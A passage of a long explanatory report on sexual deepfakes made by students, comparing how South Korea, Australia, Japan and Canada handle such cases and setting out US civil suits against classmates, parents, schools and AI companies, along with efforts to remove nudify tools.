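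*경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a public institute in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, found that both victims and offenders were concentrated among people in their teens and twenties. It also identified a youth culture that takes pleasure in breaking moral rules as one of the offenders' motives. That motive fits the Telegram rooms, which rewarded members for going further, better than it fits a boy who tries an app by himself.

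#### The line at 14

South Korean courts cannot punish a child who was under 14 at the time of the offence, but a family court can order protective measures from the age of 10. These range from placing the child in a parent's care, through probation and compulsory courses, to a stay in a juvenile training school.

In a July 2026 case, police in southern Gyeonggi caught eight boys from one middle school for making and sharing sexual deepfakes based on everyday photographs of girls at the school. There were ten victims. Police sent the four boys who were 14 or older to prosecutors and the four younger ones to the juvenile division of the court, according to *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026), a report in the Seoul newspaper 서울신문. Boys in the same year group can therefore be treated differently because of their birthdays. The difference may be smaller in practice, since prosecutors can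 also pass a 14-year-old's case to the family court, or drop it if he completes a course.

In November, *같은 학교 남중생 13명, 성범죄 혐의로 무더기 송치* (방, 2026) reported that police had referred 13 boys from a middle school in the same province. The two groups may overlap.

Public pressure to lower the age limit is strong, driven more by youth crime in general than by deepfakes. In July 2026, a government-run public consultation recommended lowering the limit from 14 to 13, but only for violent, serious or repeated offences (홍, 2026, *촉법소년 공론화 결론…"강력·중대·반복범죄는 14세→13세 하향*). The limit was still 14 in early December. Whether a sexual deepfake would count as a serious offence would depend on how the legislature defined the term.

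#### School violence committees

A student who makes a sexual deepfake also faces a separate hearing before a school violence review committee. These committees sit at the district education office, so the school does not judge its own pupils, and parents make up at least a third of the members. They can choose from nine measures, ranging from a written apology to expulsion.

From 2022 to August 2024, Korean school committees dealt with 629 deepfake cases and expelled two students. *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2024) gives the expulsion rate as three per cent, but two out of 629 is 0.3 per cent. The headline is a fair description of most outcomes, but the expulsion rate is a poor measure of leniency because the committees cannot expel pupils from elementary or middle school, where education is compulsory. The harshest penalty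 they can give a 14-year-old is a forced transfer to another school.

Jeon Su-min, a lawyer quoted in the article, said that committees treat deepfakes as violence that did not happen face to face, so they usually punish it lightly. They also tend to see no point in moving an offender to another class if the victim is already in a different one. But the two students may still meet in the corridor, in the canteen or on the bus, where parents in Miami said their daughters felt uncomfortable.

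In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Schools do little to help victims of deepfake sex crimes*, one mother said that a boy from the next class had put her daughter's face on naked bodies. After the family reported him to the committee, she said, they had to prove the case themselves. Girls kept attending school with the boys who had made the images.

Education authorities have acted more firmly when the victim was a teacher. In South Chungcheong province, a middle school pupil with a record of awards sent a teacher's profile pictures to someone online and commissioned a deepfake. A teachers' rights committee ordered him to transfer schools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Model Student Who Requested Illegal Synthesis Using Teacher's SNS Profile*. One case doesn't establish a pattern, but he received the harshest measure that most students his age could face for making a deepfake, even though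 he had not made the image himself.

#### A wider law and fewer cases

South Korea made sexual deepfakes a specific crime in 2020, but the law punished making one only if the maker intended to distribute it. A student who said he had made the image for himself had a defence, at least if the person shown was an adult. Viewing or keeping such images was not a crime either. When the image showed a minor, prosecutors could use the much harsher law on child sexual exploitation material, but that law was not written with schoolboys in mind and has a minimum sentence of five years for production.

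In September 2024, about a month after Telegram chat rooms for sharing sexual deepfakes came to light, South Korea's National Assembly made it a crime to create one, whatever the maker planned to do with it. It also raised the maximum sentence from five years in prison to seven. Buying, keeping or watching a sexual deepfake can now bring up to three years.

Arrests in South Korea rose steeply. From November 2024 to October 2025, police recorded 1,553 deepfake cases, and 895 of the suspects (61.8 per cent) were teenagers, according to The Korea Herald. A broader law produces more suspects even if behaviour doesn't change, so the rise is weak evidence that more students were making images.

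However, the newest police figures, published on 16 November 2026, show a decrease, from 1,603 deepfake cases in January to October 2025 to 1,176 in the same months of 2026 (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*). The police attribute the decrease to heavier penalties and a coordinated government response.

The total for the campaign year, from mid-November 2025 to the end of October 2026, is 1,168, which is smaller than the total for the ten months inside it. The previous year's totals have the same discrepancy. Police must be counting in two ways, perhaps because an image of a minor can be recorded both as a deepfake and as child exploitation material. Both counts fell by about a quarter, so the fall in recorded cases is probably real.

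The decline in reports may overstate the fall in deepfakes. Reports jumped in the autumn of 2024 because the subject was in the news every day, and some of the decline could be victims going back to keeping quiet. If penalties did deter people, they did not clearly deter teenagers more than adults. Teenagers made up 59 per cent of deepfake suspects in the latest campaign year, almost the same as the year before, when their share had fallen to about 62 per cent from 80 per cent in 2024. In the latest campaign, police caught a man in his twenties who had advertised fakes made from photographs of customers' acquaintances, and 112 people, all male, who had sent him pictures and bought the results.

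Some teenagers do go to prison. In September 2026 a court in Incheon sentenced one to prison who, while in middle school, had put the faces of five teachers on nude pictures and posted them online. He had also made images of six other people, including middle school girls, and supplied them to a Telegram room. The court ordered him into custody immediately, according to 서울신문's *딥페이크로 교사 성착취물 제작한 10대 법정 구속* (2026). With 11 victims and public posting, this was much more serious than an ordinary classroom case, but it involved far fewer victims than the Lancaster case, in which both boys were sent home on probation.

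### Australia

In June 2024, fake nude images of about 50 girls from Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a private school west of Melbourne, appeared online. Police arrested a teenage boy and released him while they investigated. No court result appears to be public. In February 2025, another school in the state of Victoria, Gladstone Park Secondary College, suspended two students over sexual deepfakes of schoolmates. Early reports said there may have been as many as 60 victims.

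Both cases led to calls for new laws, although Australia already had severe ones. Federal law bans sending "child abuse material" by phone or internet, and the definition includes a representation of someone who is or appears to be under 18. The maximum sentence is 15 years in prison. Parliament required the Attorney-General's personal consent to prosecute anyone who was under 18 at the time of the offence, to keep the law from being used against teenagers who swap pictures. Few legislatures have built a safeguard for children into a law against child abuse images. But state police can avoid this one by charging the student under state law.

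Australia's federal Act of 2024, which the press often presents as the country's deepfake law, would not apply to most school cases because it covers only sexual material depicting adults. It bans sharing such material without consent, whether real or fake, with up to six years in prison, or seven if the person who shared a fake also made it. The government left out minors because the child abuse material offences already covered them. The state of Victoria goes further. Since 2023 it has been a crime there to produce an intimate image of someone without consent, including a digitally created one, even if no one shares it.

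The age of criminal responsibility is 10 in most of Australia. Victoria raised it to 12 in 2025, and the Australian Capital Territory has raised it to 14, with exceptions for very serious offences. Where children of 12 or 13 can be charged, the prosecution must also prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. This requirement doesn't apply to a 14-year-old, but Victorian police can give a warning or caution instead of laying a charge, and for a first offence a warning or caution is more likely than a charge.

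Australia stands out for having a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that deals with individual images. It takes complaints directly from victims, including children and their parents. It can order a platform or the person who posted an image to remove it, usually within 24 hours, and can ask a court for civil penalties. The legal definition of an intimate image includes altered pictures, so nobody has to show that the picture is real. The criminal standard of proof does not apply either.

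In June 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, wrote to education ministers urging schools to report deepfakes to the police. Her office had received more than twice as many reports of altered intimate images from under-18s in the previous 18 months as in the seven years before. The difference is so large partly because nudify tools hardly existed for most of those seven years. Four out of five reports involved female targets. Her office never published a school-by-school count. She also released a step-by-step guide for schools, which, like the English advice, tells staff to support the student first and not to copy or share the image.

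Inman Grant's letter suggests that Australian schools had not been reporting some incidents. State education departments set their own reporting rules, and a private school worried about its reputation has the same reasons not to report incidents as one in Pennsylvania.

### Japan

Japan has fewer recorded cases than South Korea, but the number is rising quickly. Police handled 123 sexual deepfake cases with child victims in the first half of 2026, compared with 60 a year earlier and 114 in all of 2025, according to Jiji Press's *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026). Junior high school students, who are mostly 12 to 15, accounted for 79 of the victims.

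An earlier Japanese police count covered 79 cases from January to September 2025. About half the people responsible were classmates of the victims, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors Spark Police Action in Japan* (2025), a summary that software wrote from news reports. If that is right, it is one of the few national figures for the share of deepfakes made by classmates, and a school-based programme could address only about half of the problem.

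Japan's education ministry has focused mostly on prevention. On 12 March 2026 it asked every education board in the country to use new teaching materials on sexual deepfakes. The request, 文部科学省's *性的ディープフェイクによる児童生徒の被害・加害防止のための広報啓発資料の活用等について（依頼）* (2026), warns that students are often the offenders as well as the victims, and that the photographs can come from school events and graduation albums. Schools publish many of those pictures themselves, so they could publish fewer without a change in the law, though students could still take new ones with their phones.

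Japan's child pornography law covers pictures of a real child's body or pose, and lawyers disagree about whether a real face on an invented body qualifies. Police have often used other offences, such as defamation, which requires the maker to have spread the image. A student who makes one but doesn't share it may therefore have broken no national law. In 2025, Tottori Prefecture banned making such images of children.

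Children under 14 are not criminally responsible. Police and prosecutors send nearly all cases involving juveniles 14 and older to a family court. The court can close the case after an inquiry, order probation or send the child to a training school, and it transfers only serious cases for an adult-style trial. Because the hearings are closed, it is as hard as in the United States to find out what happens to students who made deepfakes.

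### Canada

In a well-documented Canadian case, parents at Collège Béliveau, a grade 7–12 French-immersion school in Winnipeg, learned in December 2023 that someone had taken girls' photographs from social media, used AI to make the girls look nude and posted the images online. The school told families and gave material to the police. In February 2024, after consulting prosecutors, the police announced that they would not lay charges. They did not fully explain the decision, and the school division said it would deal with the matter itself.

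Two offences might have applied. The first bans sharing an intimate recording of a person without consent, but it was written for recordings of someone who was really nude and had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the time, so it fits a fake about as badly as New Jersey's privacy statute did. The second, the law on child sexual abuse material, covers any visual representation of a person "depicted as being" under 18, which seems to include a sexual deepfake. But the picture must show explicit sexual activity or have, as its dominant characteristic, the depiction of sexual organs for a sexual purpose, so a plain nude may not qualify.

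In Canada, a student who made an image but never shared it would have a further argument. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld the ban on possessing child pornography but made an exception for works that a person creates alone and keeps only for private use. The judges were thinking of drawings and diaries, and it is unclear whether the exception protects a realistic fake of a real girl. A court would have good reason to say that it does not, because the girl, unlike an imaginary character, has a claim to privacy and dignity.

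In December 2025 Canada's federal government proposed extending the intimate-image offence to sexual deepfakes. That would make a future case like Winnipeg's easier to prosecute, but a 14-year-old would probably still not go to court. The country's youth justice law, which applies from age 12, presumes that measures outside court, such as a warning or a referral to a community programme, are adequate for a first non-violent offence.

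### A 14-year-old in six countries

The table assumes a first offence by a 14-year-old who made a sexual deepfake of a classmate of the same age. The usual outcome listed for Spain is based on a judgment and national court statistics, and the one for South Korea on several cases. For England and Wales, Australia, Japan and Canada, the outcome is mostly inferred from general youth justice rules, because few results are public.

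| Country | Age of criminal responsibility | Is making the image an offence if nobody else sees it? | Usual or likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 14 | Probably, under the child pornography law | Supervised release with compulsory classes |
| England and Wales | 10 | Yes | A police record without prosecution, a caution, or a referral order |
| South Korea | 14; protective measures from 10 | Yes | A school violence measure and protective measures from a family court; prison in grave cases |
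| Australia | 10 in most places; 12 in Victoria; 14 in the Australian Capital Territory, with exceptions | Yes in Victoria | School suspension and a police warning or caution |
| Japan | 14 | Unclear under national law; banned in Tottori | A closed family court inquiry, then no order or probation |
| Canada | 12 | Unclear; the private-use exception is untested for deepfakes | Discipline by the school and no charge, or a programme outside court |

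## Whom can victims sue?

A student shown in a sexual deepfake can sue the classmate who made it, the classmate's parents, the school or the company behind the tool. The classmate is usually the easiest to find and to win against, but a 15-year-old has little money. Schools and technology companies can pay, but they are much harder to hold legally responsible. In a civil case the student only has to show that her account is more likely true than not, so a family can win even if prosecutors charged nobody.

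### The maker

In 2022 Congress gave people shown in intimate images a federal claim against anyone who discloses the images without their consent. The victim can collect a fixed $150,000 without proving her losses, and awards can be much larger. A federal judge granted $8.7 million to a woman whose naked photos a man had allegedly stolen from her phone and posted online, though she had little hope of collecting it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.J. woman awarded $8.7 million* (2025).

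Those photos were real. The 2022 law covers pictures of the uncovered body "of an identifiable individual", so it is unclear whether it covers deepfakes, as is the case with many state revenge porn laws. The Senate seems to have recognized this problem, because in 2026 it passed a bill that would keep the existing claim and add a separate one for an "intimate digital forgery".

An older law suits student victims better. Section 2255 of title 18, often called Masha's Law, lets anyone who was the victim of certain federal child-exploitation crimes as a minor sue for their losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees. Those crimes include distributing a morphed image and making one in order to distribute it. Victims can sue even if no one has been convicted, and since 2022 new claims have had no deadline.

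Victims have already used the law to win damages for fake images. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer serving as an expert witness had altered stock photographs of two real girls into sexual images to show how hard fakes are to detect. He argued that the girls, who had never seen the images, had suffered no injury. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and upheld an award of $150,000 to each girl. A deepfake maker who says that a victim would never have known if nobody had told her is making much the same argument.

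Boland's images showed sexual acts, but many deepfakes of classmates are plain nudes, which federal law does not automatically treat as child pornography. The Take It Down Act does cover plain nudes, but section 2255 does not list its crimes, so a classmate could commit one without owing the girl damages under that section. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed against Elon Musk's company xAI, argues that a nudified photograph qualifies as child pornography because the only reason to alter it was sexual. The argument is reasonable because courts consider whether a picture seems designed to arouse the viewer, but a judge would have to accept it for each image.

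Some states, including California, Illinois and Minnesota, let people sue specifically over sexual deepfakes. Elsewhere a student can use older claims such as defamation, since a convincing fake falsely implies that she posed nude. That claim is weaker if the maker told everyone the picture was fake. She can also sue for intentionally causing severe emotional distress, whether or not viewers believed the picture, but she has to prove how badly it affected her, which can mean handing over her medical records.

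### The Westfield lawsuit

The best-known suit against a classmate arose at Westfield High School in New Jersey, where the district told some parents in October 2023 that their daughters had been identified as victims. According to The Westfield Leader (2024), the complaint alleges that a boy took clothed pictures of several girls from social media, altered them to look nude and shared them with other students. He had allegedly asked to follow one girl's private Instagram account the summer before.

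Her family sued the boy and his parents in federal court in early 2024, after the police confirmed that there would be no criminal charges. The family asked for $150,000 for each image, according to WPG Talk Radio. The request is ambitious because courts have generally awarded the fixed sum in section 2255 once per victim, not once per image. The suit also accuses public institutions, including the police, of failing to protect the girls, according to TAPinto's *Lawsuit Criticizes Lack of Charges in Westfield Fake Nude Pix Case* (2024).

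No judgment or settlement in the case appears to have been made public by early December 2026, nearly three years later. The families may have settled privately, or the case may still be pending.

Both students are anonymous in the court papers. For many victims, anonymity matters as much as the money, because a lawsuit under a girl's real name would permanently link her to the images. Judges do not grant anonymity automatically. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge in California let a group of women suing xAI keep their names secret, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable.

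### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act is the bill that would create the new claim for digital forgeries. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026).

According to a summary in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the bill would let victims sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual deepfake of them without their consent, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. A student who asks a friend to make a fake of a classmate, and receives it, would therefore be liable along with the friend. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

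The victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and any profits the defendant made. Judges could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the images. She would have ten years to sue, starting when she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later. A girl who found out at 14 could sue until she turned 28.

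The bill would make individuals liable, but not platforms, according to Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* (2026). It would give student victims a stronger claim against a classmate who probably can't pay.

The House had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act as of 17 November, when Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, urged it to act, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill will expire if it does not pass both chambers before a new Congress begins in January. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* therefore calls the weeks before the House's December break the last chance to avoid starting again.

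### The maker's parents

American parents are not automatically liable for what their children do. A victim normally has to show that the parents were themselves careless, meaning that they knew or should have known their child needed supervision and failed to provide it.

A 2014 Georgia decision shows how victims of deepfakes could sue a classmate's parents. A 13-year-old boy and a friend created a fake Facebook profile of a classmate, using a distorted photograph of her. The school told the boy's parents, but the page stayed up for another 11 months. The Georgia Court of Appeals held that a jury could find the parents negligent during those months. It did not hold them responsible for the page's creation, because they had no reason to expect it.

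On this reasoning, parents would owe nothing if they first heard of a nudify tool when detectives arrived with a warrant, but could owe a lot if the school had told them their son was making fake nudes and they left him with the same phone and accounts. A school that calls parents promptly therefore also helps victims by putting the parents on notice.

Most states also have laws that make parents pay for harm their children cause deliberately, even without proof that the parents were careless, but these laws usually have low limits or cover only certain kinds of harm. Pennsylvania's law limits what parents owe to $1,000 per injured person and $2,500 in total for one continuous series of acts. If 59 girls split $2,500 equally, each would get about $42.

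Homeowners' insurance sometimes covers claims that parents were negligent, but it rarely covers deliberate acts. A suit that names the parents may therefore be more likely to result in payment than one against the boy alone.

### What a school has to have done wrong

The test for suing a school under Title IX comes from *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999). A fifth-grade girl in Georgia had endured months of sexual remarks and touching by a classmate. She and her mother complained repeatedly, but the school took more than three months even to let her change seats. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a school can owe damages for one student's harassment of another.

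A school is liable only if it had substantial control over the harasser and the setting, actually knew about the harassment, and responded in a clearly unreasonable way, which the Court called deliberate indifference. The harassment must also have been so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it effectively denied the victim equal access to education.

The 2020 Title IX rule borrows the last part of this test but is stricter about knowledge, since telling any school employee is enough to trigger the school's duties. For damages, courts usually ask whether someone with the power to correct the problem knew. That includes a principal but may not include a teacher. A victim who tells only a teacher can therefore oblige the school to act under the rule without being able to win damages.

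### Applying the test to a tip

The families in Lancaster allege, roughly, that the school received an anonymous tip that a named student had AI-made nudes of classmates, and that after the principal asked him and he denied it, the school did nothing else for six months while he made more.

The school would first argue that it had heard only a rumour and did not know about any harassment. Courts differ on what counts as knowledge. In *Doe v. Fairfax County School Board* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that a school has actual knowledge once it receives a report that a reasonable person would read as alleging sexual harassment, even if staff do not believe it. The tip would almost certainly meet that standard.

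Deliberate indifference is harder to prove. The school took some action, and judges are reluctant to second-guess how principals handle discipline. Carelessness isn't enough, so a school that investigated poorly but in good faith can win. The families would point out that the school could easily have interviewed the boy's friends, called the police or phoned the parents. Their case would be much stronger if the school received a second warning and still did nothing.

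The school could also argue that there was no harassment in the legal sense when the tip arrived, because the girls did not yet know the images existed and so had not lost anything at school. The families would answer that the harm came later and that the school could have prevented it.

Courts also disagree about what must happen after a school learns of harassment for it to be liable. In *Kollaritsch v. Michigan State University*, a 2019 university case, the Sixth Circuit required further harassment of the same student. The First and Tenth Circuits have accepted that a school can be liable if its inaction left the student vulnerable to further harassment. Under the stricter rule, the result could depend on the dates of the image files, because a girl whose picture the boy made before the tip could lose while a classmate whose picture he made afterwards could win.

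In a 2022 case from Nashville, the Sixth Circuit held that its same-student requirement did not apply to high schools. High school students had circulated videos of girls' sexual encounters at school, and the court revived the girls' claims. Those videos were real, but they spread much as deepfakes do.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a Title IX damages claim over deepfakes made by classmates. The Lancaster case and the October 2026 suit against the Davis School District in Utah could produce the first rulings.

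### What a school would have to pay

Victims who win a Title IX suit might not receive much money. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court held that victims of discrimination cannot recover damages for emotional distress under two similar laws that also apply to recipients of federal funds. Most lower courts have since applied the same rule to Title IX. A girl could still claim financial losses, such as the cost of moving to another school, but the main harm of a sexual deepfake is humiliation and fear, which these courts do not compensate.

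State negligence claims allow damages for distress, and ordinary carelessness can be enough. But public schools in many states have partial immunity, and some states require families to give formal notice of a claim within as little as 90 days. Families who wait for the school to finish its investigation can miss the deadline.

Private schools have no such immunity, and parents may also be able to sue them for breaking the enrolment contract. They are often harder to sue under Title IX, though, because many take no federal money.

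### ClothOff

In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the operators of a nudify tool called ClothOff. She alleges that in 2023 a classmate used it to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude, Indicator reported. A Yale Law School professor, several students and a trial lawyer filed the case for her. They want the court to order the operators to pay damages, delete the images, stop using them to train AI models and take the tool offline, according to Fox News.

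Unlike a suit against a classmate, this one targets the business that profits from the images. But TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reported that locating the defendants had been a challenge. New Jersey 101.5 reported that the company named in the complaint is registered in the British Virgin Islands and that the two people named as developers apparently live in Minsk, Belarus.

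A lawsuit cannot go ahead until the plaintiff formally delivers the papers to the defendants. If the defendants are abroad, the plaintiff usually has to send translated documents through a government office in their country, which can take months and requires an address. If that fails, an American judge can allow another method, such as email. The plaintiff must also show that the operators did enough business in the United States for an American court to have power over them.

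If the defendants never respond, the girl can win by default, but her judgment would be against a shell company and two people in a country whose courts are unlikely to enforce it. More than a year after she filed the case, no ruling appears to be public.

### xAI and Stability AI

xAI, which has offices in California and renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, is much easier to find. Three Tennessee teenagers sued it in federal court in March 2026, in a proposed class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. They allege that a man or boy who had befriended one of them used an app running on Grok to make sexual images of them from ordinary photographs. He allegedly had images of at least 18 other girls, many from the same school, and traded some of the images online. Police arrested him in December 2025.

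In July, the plaintiffs added a second defendant, Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The suit also gained two plaintiffs, young women whose pictures adults had allegedly used to make deepfakes. The people accused of making the images include one plaintiff's stepfather, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). At least two of the accused were adults, but the legal questions would be the same if a classmate had used the tools.

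The case against xAI relies on Grok running on the company's own servers. The plaintiffs say that the photographs were lawful when users uploaded them and became CSAM only when xAI's computers altered them, so xAI itself produced and distributed it. They therefore seek damages under section 2255, among other claims. The company is likely to argue that its users are responsible. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Even if the plaintiffs are right about the servers, they must still prove that xAI acted knowingly.

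Stability AI's position is different because it publishes its models for others to download and does not normally see what people make with them. The plaintiffs mainly claim that it released an unsafe product. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says that Stability AI introduced stronger safety restrictions, found that the restricted version was less popular, and removed the restrictions from the next release. Stability AI told NPR that it had robust safeguards and that any suggestion safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong".

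#### Which tool made the image?

The three original plaintiffs also have to prove which company's model made their pictures. Based on what police had told one girl's mother, the March complaint alleged that the app on the suspect's phone used Grok. The July version adds that the app relied on Stability AI's tools. Both can be true, since an app can send requests to more than one model, but each company can then argue that the other's model made the pictures.

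School cases will often have the same problem. The girl has at most the picture, which doesn't reliably identify the software. The maker's phone, app purchases and account records are better evidence, but he may have erased it by the time a civil lawyer can ask for it. Victims' lawyers should send his family a written demand to preserve the phone in the first few days. Police can seize the phone sooner, but they don't always share what they find with the victim's lawyer. The Lancaster families still can't name the company they want to sue.

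#### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. This makes it very difficult to sue Snapchat or Discord over images that students share there. The law also protects app stores. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent investment apps in Google's store because of Section 230, though the plaintiffs may try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. A victim who sued a store for selling a nudify app would face the same defence.

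A company whose software generates the image is in a weaker position, because the protection does not cover material the company helped create. The plaintiffs suing xAI call the image "the model's own creation". The company can reply that the user supplied the photograph and the request, and that its software only carried out the instruction. The plaintiffs have the better argument, since the girl in the photograph was clothed and the software added everything that makes the picture harmful. But no appeals court appears to have decided the question for AI-generated images.

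The plaintiffs have two other ways around Section 230. One is to sue over the product's design rather than its content. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the California court, allowed a suit alleging that a Snapchat speed filter had encouraged fatal reckless driving.

The other is sex-trafficking law, for which Congress added a specific exception in 2018. That is why a suit about fake pictures includes a trafficking claim, though that claim looks like the weakest one. The Ninth Circuit has held that the company's own conduct must amount to trafficking, and trafficking generally means causing someone to take part in a commercial sex act, which the girl in a deepfake never did.

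#### Latest rulings

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public ruling on the substance of the Tennessee teenagers' claims. In September, the same court refused to pause a separate class action over Grok, brought mostly by adults, or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. By late October, it had named interim lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in that case.

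xAI had argued that three of the four plaintiffs accepted a rule requiring suits in Texas when they clicked through updated terms on X, its social media platform, KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The fourth was not alleged to be an X user at all. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. Most students in deepfakes are in her position, because it was the classmate who opened the app and accepted its terms.

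## Can the nudify tools be removed?

Companies and governments have removed many nudify tools, but the trade has survived. Nine of the ten most popular nudify websites still worked in the European Union the day after its ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too little time to judge a law, but app stores, advertising networks and city lawyers had been acting against these tools since 2024.

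### What a tool depends on

An operator who sells fake nudes needs an AI model, computers to run it, a website or app, and ways for customers to find and pay for the service. Other companies supply most of these, and most of their business is with lawful customers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps these dependencies using more than a hundred sources, including news investigations, platform rules and state laws. It identifies 11 kinds of technology, from training data and models to search engines, app stores and payment processors.

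When a company or regulator acts on one part alone, an app disappears and another takes its place, as the title describes. Ding and colleagues blame this partly on vague laws. Several American states punish the "creation" of AI-generated intimate images without making clear whether the creator is the user, the app or the company that built the model. The teenagers suing xAI are asking a court to settle much the same question. The map sorts the technologies but does not measure them, so it can't show which would be hardest for operators to replace.

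### Models and photographs

An image model's abilities depend on the pictures it was trained on. Ding and colleagues note that a nudify app from 2019 could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women. Developers of general image models can therefore try to limit sexual output by leaving sexual pictures out of the training data, but researchers have found that a model can still generate CSAM after such filtering. If the model is open, other people can train it further on the missing material. They have made tens of thousands of variants for producing intimate images without consent, mostly of women.

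Nobody can recall the AI models behind these tools once people have downloaded them, but the sites that host the models can stop offering them. In May 2025 a large model-sharing site banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. Later that year Hugging Face, the best-known host, tightened its terms after a warning from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. These measures make it harder to build a new tool but do little about an operator who already has a working copy.

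Some researchers have tried to protect the photograph instead, by adding faint noise meant to confuse an image model. Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) found in *BODYBENCH* that four such methods did not reliably stop nudification, so schools cannot rely on them to protect yearbook photos.

### App stores

Apple and Google forbid apps that make sexual images of people without consent, but they have often acted only after an outsider pointed the apps out. In April 2024, Apple removed three such apps after 404 Media sent it links.

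The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, audited the Google and Apple app stores in January 2026, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make a clothed woman appear nude or nearly nude. The apps had more than 700 million downloads and had earned about $117 million. Apple then removed 28 apps and later restored two after their developers submitted new versions. Google suspended several.

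The download figure overstates the demand for fake nudes, because many of the apps were general image or face-swapping apps that people also use for harmless things. That also explains why the stores miss them. A reviewer can reject an app that advertises undressing, but has to test a face-swapping app to find out whether it makes nudes. The stores also have a financial reason to be slow. At the usual commission of 15 to 30 per cent, their share of $117 million would be $18 million to $35 million, which is small for either company but more than the cost of testing a few hundred apps.

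### Advertising

Young people who make sexual deepfakes most often find the tools through social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans ads for nudify tools, but Alexios Mantzarlis, who later co-founded Indicator, counted more than 8,000 ads for one group of these apps on its platforms in the first two weeks of 2025.

In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind those apps to stop it advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its checks after earlier removals. It also said operators were using harmless-looking pictures in their advertisements and switching to new web addresses when Meta blocked the old ones. By then Meta had shared more than 3,800 web addresses with other technology companies to make it harder for operators removed from one platform to move to another.

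In March 2026 a policy lawyer for RAINN told Minnesota legislators that nudify services still advertised "on mainstream social media platforms" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The passage names no platform, so it does not show whether Meta had improved. Since May 2024, Google has banned advertisers from promoting services that make sexual deepfakes.

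### Search, sign-in, hosting and payment

Search engines are the other common way people find these tools. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to the large search companies, asking them to restrict results for the tools much as they already limit results about building bombs. The attorneys general also asked payment companies to drop sellers linked to the tools. Such letters have no legal force, but the attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer laws.

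Many nudify sites let customers sign in with an existing account from another service, which makes the site look respectable and signing up easier. In August 2024 WIRED found sign-in systems from Google, Apple and Discord on large nudify sites. Apple and Discord said they had cut off the developers. In July 2025 Indicator examined 85 sites and found Google's sign-in on 54 of them. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85. Indicator estimated that the sites together earned up to $36 million a year.

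Those figures suggest that a few large companies could disrupt most of the trade if they all refused to serve it. A determined adult would probably look for another site, but a 13-year-old acting on impulse may give up when a payment fails. Refusing payments has no effect on free tools.

A 2025 California law exposes these suppliers to liability if they keep supplying a deepfake pornography service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does.

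### San Francisco and the Federal Trade Commission

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 large nudify sites in August 2024. One of his deputies proposed the suit after reading about boys making fake nudes of their classmates. People had visited the 16 sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so no victim had to come forward.

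By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. That is the best result any government has obtained against a group of dedicated sites. But sites that block California can still serve users elsewhere, and the settlement is small compared with the industry's estimated income.

On 19 May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Take It Down Act's rule that platforms must remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. That month it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. The FTC said the companies appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, and that each violation could cost them up to $53,088.

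The letters did not tell the companies to stop making fake nudes, so a company could add a request form and keep making them. The form would help few students, because the girl in the picture seldom knows which tool made it, and the only copies may be on classmates' phones.

### Grok

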